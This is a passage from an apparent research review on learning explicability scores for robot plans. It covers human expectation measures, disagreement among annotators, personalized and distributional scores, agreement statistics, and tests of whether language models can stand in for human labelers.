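The new movements mostly took the robot straight toward its goal. This fits the expectation Kulkarni and colleagues describe, but it also means a robot that simply turned to its goal and drove might have scored just as well. The model does not account for walls or pedestrians, and in one of the 20 scenarios it sent the robot toward a wall.

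Two later papers continue this work. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) notes that earlier studies mainly used perceived competence to evaluate predictions, and focuses instead on adapting a real robot's behavior while it moves. *STARS* (2026) uses all three SEAN Together ratings, including surprise. It trains on data from 80% of the 60 participants and reserves 4%, or two or three people, for the final test. That is too few to show how well a model works for people in general.

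### Expectation, comfort and competence

The studies of motion ask about several different things, and only some of their measures could train an explicability score.

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Choosing the expected movement from three videos | Expectation |
| Rating a movement as expected, predictable or surprising | Expectation |
| Predicting the robot's remaining stops | Predictability of the rest of the plan |
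| Rating how clear the robot's intentions are | Clarity of intent |
| Rating how competent the robot is | Competence |
| Standing as close to the robot as feels safe | Comfort and trust |
| Reporting mental effort and frustration | Workload |

Dragan and Srinivasa's measure, the second one, combines three statements about each movement into one rating. The rating correlated with choosing the right video (0.73), so it would be a reasonable training label that takes less effort to collect. Participants also had to describe the movement they expected before seeing any videos, which makes it harder to mistake an after-the-fact explanation for an expectation.

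Diehl and colleagues' reason for leaving out the surprise ratings doesn't apply to an explicability score, because a surprise, pleasant or unpleasant, means the robot did something the person didn't expect.

Comfort can change separately from expectation. Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand beside HERB as close as they could while still feeling sure the arm would not hit them. After watching its movements, they stood about 19 cm closer on average, and half of them stood too close to be safe. Their ratings of how comfortable they would feel working beside it barely changed, from 6.52 to 6.56 out of 7. A robot that moves as people expect may need to keep more distance from them, because they become less careful.

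### The same path with a cup and with a knife

In the example from Zhang and colleagues, people would interpret the same path very differently depending on whether the robot holds a cup or a knife. The causal model for the guide robot would give both cases the same score, because none of its features describes what the robot is carrying. A score based on the task plan without motion features can distinguish the knife from the cup, but not a slow robot from a fast one.

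Adding a motion score to a task score would not fully solve this. Suppose people would give these scores to a robot passing close by:

| Object | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Knife | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Moving fast lowers the score by 0.10 with the cup and by 0.60 with the knife. A sum of two separate scores would subtract the same amount for speed in both rows. A joint model needs features that combine the object with the movement, such as "fast, near a person, holding a knife". The untested motion features that Zhang and colleagues proposed for their CRF could form part of these combined features.

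None of these studies combines judgments of motion and task plans in one score, and no published explicability score seems to. The task plan would make such a score easier to build because it divides the motion into actions. For example, "carry the knife to the table" has a start and an end, so annotators could judge separately whether they expected the action and whether they expected the way the robot moved during it.

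A first experiment could use videos of the four cases in the table. One group would say how closely each video matched their expectations, and another would say how comfortable they would feel standing nearby. These answers could differ, because someone who has just asked for a knife expects the robot to bring one but may still step back when the robot arrives.

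## Do scores learned from some people fit others?

The people who watch a robot are rarely the ones who provided the labels used to train its explicability score. A score that fits those annotators may be wrong for the robot's owner, and none of the three main studies measured how well its score fits individual people.

| Study | Who supplied the training labels | Who judged the test plans |
|---|---|---|
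| Block-stacking robot | Unnamed labelers, probably the researchers | 13 people from a university campus |
| Car | 20 licensed drivers, four for nearly every plan | 10 people |
| Delivery robot | Two people per plan | 9 people |

Zhang and colleagues describe the block-stacking robot's training plans as "manually generated and labeled" but don't say who labeled them. The 13 participants took part only in the test, so the study trained and tested on different people. The participants accepted 97.3% of the actions in the explicable planner's plans, so labels from one small group can lead to plans that another group accepts on average.

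Even with that average, the score might not fit one of the participants at all. All 13 labeled the same videos, so if twelve of them had accepted every action, the thirteenth would have rejected about 35% of the actions. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for each participant.

Participants also had little reason to disagree, because none of them could tell heavy blocks from light ones. A technician who could read the markers on the blocks might expect the robot to leave the heavy one where it is.

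Kulkarni and colleagues don't say whether any of the ten people who judged the car's test plans were among the 20 drivers. If some were, the test partly measured how well the score fits the people it was learned from. The license requirement makes sense for questions about signaling, but it excludes passengers who don't drive. Neither paper gives much more detail about its participants. Diehl and colleagues report their online viewers' age, gender, region and familiarity with robots, which helps other researchers judge whether the results apply to the people around their own robot.

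### Where 20 drivers disagreed

The car study's questionnaire is direct evidence that people can expect different things of the same robot. The drivers answered eight questions about how the car should behave:

| The car should | Agreed | Disagreed or chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| signal before changing lanes | 20 | 0 |
| signal before turning at a four-way stop | 18 | 2 |
| slow down for an obstacle in its lane | 17 | 3 |
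| stay in the center of its lane unless changing lanes | 16 | 4 |
| slow down when it swerves off center | 15 | 5 |
| wait for a four-way stop to clear, instead of going in turn | 15 | 5 |
| signal when it starts to swerve off center | 9 | 11 |
| move over automatically for a parked emergency vehicle, instead of "whenever possible" | 9 | 11 |

The modeler built the mental model from the majority answers to the first six questions and left out the last two because opinions were divided. Some of the disagreement over emergency vehicles may come from the wording, since a driver could want the car to move over automatically whenever possible.

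A model built from the majority answer to each of six questions may not fit most drivers. The 20 drivers gave 19 minority answers to these questions in total. If their answers to different questions were unrelated, only about seven drivers would agree with the majority on all six. The true number could be anywhere from one to 15, depending on how many drivers gave those 19 answers. The model may fit even fewer drivers if the modeler used the minority's answer about four-way stops.

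A model that leaves out a question people disagreed on still favors one side. Expected plans include a signal only if something requires it, so they won't contain one unless the robot model already required a signal for swerving. That suits the 11 drivers who didn't want the signal, but the plan distances then penalize a car that signals, as the other nine wanted.

*RobotEQ-Video* (2026), a data set about which actions are appropriate for a robot, removes disagreement more thoroughly. It dropped annotators whose agreement with the others was below the group average, then excluded actions on which the remaining eight didn't clearly agree. A model can do well on such data even if it can't handle the cases that divide people.

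### When the average describes nobody

Suppose half the annotators give a plan a score of 1 and the other half give it 0. The mean is 0.5, a score nobody gave. Regression on plan distances can't do better than predicting this mean, so disagreement among annotators limits its R².

Collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem. Increasing the number of annotators from ten to 1,000 reduces the standard error of the mean from about 0.16 to about 0.016, but the mean is still wrong by 0.5 for every person.

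The mean can also lead a planner to the wrong plan. Call the divisive plan A, and suppose everyone gives a second plan, B, a score of 0.6:

| Observers | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second half | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If the costs are equal, a planner that uses the mean always chooses plan B, and everyone scores it 0.6. A planner with data on which half its observer belonged to would choose plan A for the first half and plan B for the second, and the average score would be 0.8.

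Some disagreements between observers do not affect which plan a planner chooses. If one observer scores every plan 0.2 lower than another does, the planner would choose the same plan for both, unless it required a minimum score. Researchers should therefore separate differences in strictness from differences in ranking, because only differences in ranking require different plans.

### Four kinds of prediction

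A learned model could make four kinds of prediction about plan A:

| Prediction | Result for plan A | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled score | 0.5 | Labels from any annotators |
| One score per group | 1 for the first half, 0 for the second | A way to tell which group an observer belongs to |
| One score per person | 1 or 0 | Labels or other information from that person |
| A distribution of scores | 50% chance of 1, 50% chance of 0 | Labels from many people on similar plans |

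A household robot has a few regular observers and can ask them for labels, so personal scores make sense for it. A robot in a hotel lobby can't identify its observers. With a predicted distribution of scores, it could avoid plans that more than, say, a tenth of observers would score below 0.5. Plan A would fail this test and plan B would pass.

Researchers who work with text have already developed methods for predicting how human judgments vary. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) contrasts its method, which predicts the distribution of human judgments, with classic methods, which treat disagreement as noise and try to recover a single "gold standard" label. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) models the full distribution of ratings on a graded scale. For explicability, predicting a distribution is the better starting point, because a plan can match one observer's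 expectations and violate another's without either being wrong.

The existing explicability data may have too few annotators per plan to show whether scores learned from some people fit others. The delivery study had two per plan, so if one gave a plan a 1 and the other gave it a 0, the public could be evenly divided or one annotator could have been careless.

Researchers who learn group scores have to decide how to form the groups. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree, and compares models of these clusters with models of single annotators and with a majority vote. A robot could similarly place a new owner in a cluster by asking about a few plans on which the clusters disagree. In the example above, one question about plan A would be enough.

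### Culture, appearance and expertise

Individual cultural values may be a better way to group people than nationality. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants from the United States and China differed in how autonomous they wanted a robot to be, but it also cites a finding that individual cultural values predict the social inclusion of robots better than nationality does.

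*How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people in Germany and Japan about cleaning robots. The German participants were more accepting of the robots. Surprise was directly associated with acceptance among the Japanese participants, while the direct factors among the Germans were usefulness, interest and anger. An unexpected plan might therefore affect acceptance differently in the two countries, but the survey had no questions about which plans people expected.

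The robot's appearance can also change what people expect. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots, which ranged from a one-armed machine to a very lifelike woman. Participants read about chores the robot had done and wrote the explanations they would expect from it. For the least human-like robot, 64% of the explanations referred to mental capacities, such as knowing or wanting something, compared with 74% for the most human-like one.

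Kopecka and Such found that participants were less likely to mention an instruction from the user when the robot looked more human. People may therefore be more likely to expect such a robot to act on its own initiative, and labels collected with one robot may not fit a different-looking robot carrying out the same plan. However, the correlation with appearance was weak (0.176, p = 0.018), and Kopecka and Such did not correct for the many correlations they tested. Their study also concerns expected explanations, not expected plans.

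There is less evidence on expertise. Kulkarni and colleagues mention comparing experts and non-experts in future work, and none of the main explicability studies makes that comparison. Dragan and Srinivasa's study of a robot arm suggests that experience with a robot probably matters too.

### Learning from annotators who disagree about robots

Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues apply a method from film and shopping recommendations to robot actions. Their system, described in *StARS* (2026), is unrelated to the similarly named work on robot navigation. It predicts how appropriate a particular person would find an action in a particular scene:

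predicted score = (p ⊙ q + h) · r + offsets

Here p, q and r are short lists of numbers that the program learns for the person, the scene and the action. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the dot does the same and then adds up the results. The list h is based on features of the scene, such as how far the robot is from people, and its contribution is the same for everyone. The offsets account for how strict the person is and how high scores usually are, both for the scene and overall.

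In a simplified example, each list has one entry, h is 0 and the offsets add up to 0.6. The scene has a value of 1, vacuuming has −0.2 and carrying a drink has 0.1. For a person with a value of 2, vacuuming scores 0.2 and carrying a drink scores 0.8. For a person with a value of −1, vacuuming scores 0.8 and carrying a drink scores 0.5. The model can therefore represent two people who rank the same actions in opposite orders.

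Ozbey and colleagues tested the method on two data sets, one with 444 annotators who each gave about 21 annotations and one with 12 annotators who each gave about 773. They report better predictions on both, even when each person supplies only a few ratings. But the system has no learned value of p for a new person, so it needs some ratings from that person before it can personalize its predictions. The ratings measure whether an action is appropriate, not whether people expected it.

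The same method might work for the car. The study had 20 drivers and 40 plans, and it collected scores for 159 of the 800 possible driver-plan pairs, or about 20%. Researchers could compare a pooled regression with one that also estimates how each driver differs from the rest, if they still know which driver gave each score.

Another way to personalize predictions is to describe the person to the model. Shufan Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, had ten people choose their preferred robot actions in 1,800 scenarios. The ten were the most dissimilar of 20 people who filled in a 78-item questionnaire about their personality, trust in robots and other traits, so they may disagree more than a random group would. Vision-language models then predicted each person's choices, with and without a profile based on the questionnaire.

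Profiles raised all 18 models' overall scores by 2 to 17 percentage points. These gains are inflated because the researchers tried ten versions of the profile and reported the best one for each person and model.

The scoring method raises a more serious doubt. Half of the score measures how closely the predicted actions match the chosen ones, and the other half depends only on whether the prediction includes at least one chosen action. Each scenario has five actions, and participants chose 2.24 of them on average. A program that always picked all five would score roughly 80% without using any information about the person, which is higher than the 74.8% scored by the best model with a profile.

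Profiles could help partly by leading models to pick more actions. In the paper's example, a model picks one action without a profile and three with one. For one participant, one model scored between 75.8% and 78.4% with all ten versions of the profile, compared with 58.8% without a profile. Giving the model someone else's profile would show how much of the gain depends on information about the right person.

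### Agreement between annotators

The block-stacking, car and delivery studies report no measure of agreement between annotators. The Cronbach's alpha values in the block-stacking test only measure how consistent people's labels were with their own ratings.

The simplest measure, the share of labels on which two people agree, would be misleading for plans like these. If two participants each accepted a random 97.3% of the actions, they would agree on about 95% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

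kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agreed on 96% of the actions, kappa would be only about 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and allows for missing ratings. It would suit the car study because each driver scored only some of the plans.

Cronbach's alpha can also be high when individuals agree only weakly, because it rises with the number of raters. *Mind Your Manners!* (2020) reports values of 0.885 and 0.851 for ratings of robot actions, with 15 opinions per scene. If the calculation treated the 15 opinions as separate measures, the average correlations between two people were only about 0.34 and 0.28. The average of 15 people's ratings can be reliable even when one person's rating poorly predicts another's.

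Researchers also need to know how consistent each person is. *RobotEQ 3.0* repeats 20 scenarios without telling participants and checks how many of their choices stay the same. If someone accepts a plan and later rejects it, a model that fails to predict the second answer may still represent that person's expectations accurately.

### Testing a score on new people

A test on held-out annotators trains the model without one person's labels, predicts those labels, and repeats this for each person. Diehl and colleagues did this for their guide robot. For an explicability score, the test should also leave out the plans that the person labeled, so that both the person and the plans are new to the model. In the car study, leaving out one driver and that driver's eight plans would remove about 32 of the 159 scores, so enough would remain to try the test.

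The results should include both the average error and how much errors vary from person to person. A pooled score is a natural baseline, and each person's consistency on repeated plans indicates how accurate any prediction could be. To test personal scores, each new person could label 30 plans, ten to adapt the model and 20 to test it. The car study's eight plans per driver are too few for this.

The number of participants limits how well a test can show that a score fits other people, however many plans each participant labels. Even if a score fitted all 13 participants in a test, it could still fail for up to about 20% of similar people, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 60 participants and no failures, that limit falls to about 5%. Both figures apply only to people like the participants, so a test on students would not show whether the score fits older people.

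## Can a language model replace the human labelers?

A language model could label plans without human annotators. A program would describe the robot, its goal and its plan in text, then prompt the model to judge whether a human observer would find the behavior explicable. Labels would cost little, and nobody would have to list subgoals first. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) tested an early form of this idea on two related questions: how appropriate people find a robot's actions and how much they trust it.

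### GPT-4 as the observer

In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (January 2024), Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo the question about explicability. They wrote 20 situations, covering four kinds of behavior in each of five domains. The behavior could be explicable, legible, predictable or obfuscatory (hiding the robot's goal). The domains were a robot called Fetch that carries a block, a rover on a grid with blocked passages, a grid in which a designer places obstacles, a rescue robot that delivers medical kits, and a robot that handles crates at a port.

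Each prompt defined the kind of behavior and asked for a judgment and a reason. The researchers put the same questions to 100 online participants, 20 for each domain.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5-turbo on every kind of behavior except predictability, where they tied. Verma and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's answers matched people's because a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found no significant difference between them. But this test only compares how often each answer occurs. If people said yes to ten of twenty questions and GPT-4 said yes only to the other ten, the test would find no difference, even though GPT-4 and the people disagreed on every question.

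People's own answers raise a bigger problem. Few of them gave the answer that the researchers intended for explicability:

| Explicability situation | Participants who gave the intended answer |
|---|---|
| Fetch tucks in its arms and crouches before picking up a block | 30% |
| The rover takes a detour around obstacles the observer doesn't know about | 60% |
| Which of two grids makes the robot's plan easy to expect? | 55% |
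| The rescue robot fetches the farther of two medical kits | 35% |
| The port robot takes in a new crate before loading one | 40% |

The average accuracy for explicability is 44%, compared with 75% to 83% for the other three kinds of behavior. The paper reports an average accuracy of at least 69% in every domain, but those averages combine all four kinds, so they don't show the low accuracy for explicability.

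An explicability score has to predict what people think, so a model that gave the intended answer to all four yes-or-no questions about explicability would be a poor annotator. The intended answer was always "no", but in three of the four questions, most participants found the plan explicable. Always answering "no" would match a randomly chosen participant 44% of the time, while always giving the majority's answer would match 62% of the time.

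Some prompts also contained part of the answer. The rover prompt includes the route the observer expects, so the model only has to detect that the robot took a different one. In practice, a planner doesn't have the expected route.

### Irrelevant and inconsistent context

Verma and colleagues then changed the prompts in two ways. In one version, the robot wore a label such as "Explicable Agent", but the prompt added that the observer could not read. The label should have made no difference, but GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four kinds of behavior. The other version said that the observer could not see the robot, so the right answer was "can't say". GPT-4 chose it in only one of the 20 situations.

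The second failure matters more for explicability, because whether a plan looks odd or sensible depends on what the observer sees and knows. A description of the block-stacking robot's plan might mention that one block is heavy. The model would then have to judge the plan as an observer who doesn't know this would.

The researchers tested how people cope with such changes in only one situation, a legibility question with a video of the real Fetch robot. When they blurred the robot, 75% of 20 participants answered "can't say". The researchers also gave GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the same video with four different numbers of frames. In three of the four cases, its answer stated that the robot was not clearly visible but still called the plan legible.

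In a third test, the models answered the same question ten times. GPT-4 switched between yes and no, and GPT-3.5-turbo gave irrelevant answers. The figures in the main text come from the most random setting the models offered, so some switching was inevitable. A labeling program would use a less random setting or take the majority of several answers.

### What newer models can judge

These results are for models from late 2023. No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a newer model's explicability labels with people's. The closest recent tests are about whether a robot's behavior is socially appropriate.

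*RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,035 images of scenes as a robot would see them, most of them computer-generated. At least three annotators judged whether each possible next action was proper, and the majority set the label. Of the 3,171 actions in the final set, 63.2% were labeled proper. The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for proper and improper actions. The table also shows how often each model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator, averaged over the generated and real images.

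| Judge | Macro-F1 | Agreement with one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.9% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.2% | 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.4% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.5% | 65.5% |
| People | 89.6% | 82.1% |

GPT-5.5 labeled 73.7% of the actions in the generated images correctly, only about ten percentage points more than always answering "proper" would. It made mistakes in both directions. It could label it proper to scold a child loudly to keep him away from something dangerous, and improper to close a bedroom door while the homeowner was changing clothes.

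GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL agreed with individual annotators about equally often, but GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 was nine points lower. It probably made most of its errors on one of the two classes, a pattern that average agreement does not show.

Appropriateness also differs from explicability. Fang and colleagues mention a robot that fetches water in someone else's glass, which is improper but easy to understand. People are puzzled by the robot that darkens a room by standing in the window, though it does nothing improper. The models in this test also judged each action from one image, while the rover's drive back to location 4 was odd only because of its earlier actions.

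Video supplies some of that history. *RobotEQ-Video*, from September 2026, tested 48 models on clips that mostly last six to ten seconds, with four annotators per clip. The best model, GPT-5.6-Luna, averaged 79.5 across four measures, compared with 86.9 for people. In the generated clips, it found 85.2% of the improper actions, almost as many as people did (87.5%). But only 68.5% of the actions it labeled improper were improper, compared with 86.3% for people.

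Models may be worse at judging what a person is thinking than what is visible. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), an expert checked how well a model interpreted people near a robot. The model handled 14 of 17 distance-based cases correctly, but described people's behavior correctly in only 65 of 108 gaze-based cases. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) found a similar split in Gemini Robotics-ER, a model specialized for robots. It was better than GPT-4o-mini at detecting a robot's errors and competence but worse at detailed social judgments. Explicability depends on the observer's beliefs about the robot, so it may also be harder for models to judge.

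### When 95% of actions are explicable

Suppose people label 950 of 1,000 actions explicable and the other 50 inexplicable. A program that labels every action explicable is 95% accurate, but it finds none of the inexplicable actions. It gives every plan a score of 1, so a planner that used it would choose by plan cost alone.

The table compares this program with an invented labeler and with one that makes errors at the rates of GPT-5.6-Luna in the generated clips:

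| Labeler | Accuracy | Inexplicable actions found | Explicable actions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "explicable" | 95% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 |
| Invented labeler | 93% | 40 of 50 | 60 of 950 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna's error rates | 75% | 43 of 50 | 247 of 950 |

The invented labeler is less accurate than the program that always gives the same answer, but far more useful. The labeler in the last row finds more inexplicable actions than the others, but about 85% of its warnings are false. Its false alarm rate might be lower for ordinary robot plans, because *RobotEQ-Video* leaves out actions that are trivial to judge.

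The opposite failure also occurs in practice. LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, a small open model, was 64.9% accurate on the generated clips but found only 17.7% of the improper actions.

### Replacing annotators

A model could replace annotators if it agreed with a randomly chosen person about as often as a second person would. Requiring higher agreement would be unreasonable, because people disagree with each other. The comparison should treat explicable and inexplicable actions separately and include new domains, where there would be no human labels to reveal the model's mistakes. GPT-5.5 falls about ten points short of this standard on appropriateness, even when the two kinds of action are combined.

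Testing how well a model finds inexplicable actions takes many human labels when those actions are rare. If a model finds 40 of 50 inexplicable actions, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%. If 5% of actions are inexplicable, people would have to label about 1,000 actions to find 50 inexplicable ones.

Researchers could start by testing a language model against human labels they already have. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) gave language models the material from three studies, with 186, 126 and 239 participants, and compared their answers with people's. The 16 block-stacking videos would suit such a test, as would the ratings of surprise that Diehl and colleagues left out of their work on the guide robot. Researchers would still need to confirm a good result on unpublished plans, because published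 examples may have been in the model's training data.

When 20 people label a plan, some of their mistakes cancel out, but one model asked 20 times may repeat the same mistake each time. Weiner and Korpan raise a similar concern about teams of robots that share a model, where one systematic error could affect many decisions.

A planner could also skip the labels and query the language model during its search. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a system that turns a model's guidance into a cost for an ordinary planner, which still chooses the robot's movement. This could get expensive for task plans. Fang and colleagues paid about two cents per question for GPT-5.5, so scoring 10,000 partial plans would cost about $200. An extensive search would also favor plans that the model scores too highly, as it does with a learned score. Training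 a CRF on the model's labels would cost less per search, but the CRF would add its own errors to the model's.

### Adding labels to a small human set

When people have already labeled some plans, a language model's labels are good enough to add if a score trained on both sets predicts held-out human labels better than one trained on the human labels alone, with no fixed level of agreement required. Researchers should check this separately for inexplicable actions, since thousands of extra "explicable" labels could improve overall accuracy while making the score miss more of the inexplicable ones.

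People could also use the model to select which actions to label. At the error rates in the last row of the table, it would flag 290 of the 1,000 actions, including 43 of the 50 inexplicable ones. People would check those 290 and skip the other 710, about 1% of which would be inexplicable. Annotators would spend a few seconds correcting each false alarm, which would keep the wrong label out of the training data.

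The seven missed actions could still cause trouble if they were all of one kind, such as moving a heavy block that looks light. People should therefore also label a random sample of the unflagged actions.

### Proposing task labels for people to confirm

A language model could also suggest what an action is for, such as "recharge" when the rover drives to a charger, and let a person accept or correct the suggestion. Offering three suggestions saves work if the person's own label is usually among them, even if agreement on the first suggestion is fairly low.

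Empty labels need a stricter standard, because the model's suggestion can supply a purpose that the annotator would never have thought of. If the model suggests "block the sunlight" for the robot's drive to the window, a puzzled annotator may accept it, and the action then counts as explicable.

The study by Verma and colleagues shows that people can pick a sensible reason for a judgment they didn't make. Only 30% of participants called the Fetch robot's plan inexplicable. Verma and colleagues then told everyone that it was inexplicable and asked why, and 85% picked the intended reason. Their choice doesn't prove that they had changed their minds, because one of the other two options was that no plan is explicable.

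This effect would barely lower average agreement. Suppose people working alone leave 50 of 1,000 actions unlabeled because they find them inexplicable, and with suggestions they leave only 20 of those unlabeled. If their other labels stay the same, the two sets agree on 97% of the actions, even though 60% of the inexplicable ones now have labels. To avoid this, annotators could say whether each action makes sense to them before they see the suggestions.
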